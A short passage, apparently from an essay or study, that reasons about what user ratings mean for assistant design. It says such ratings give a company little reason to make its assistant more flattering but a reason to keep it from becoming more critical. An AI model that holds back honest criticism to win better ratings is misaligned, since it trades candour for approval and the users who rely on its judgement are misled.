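If the pattern holds, a company that relies on user ratings has little reason to make its default assistant more flattering. It would also have a reason not to make the assistant more critical, unless the assistant could criticize users more without seeming disrespectful.
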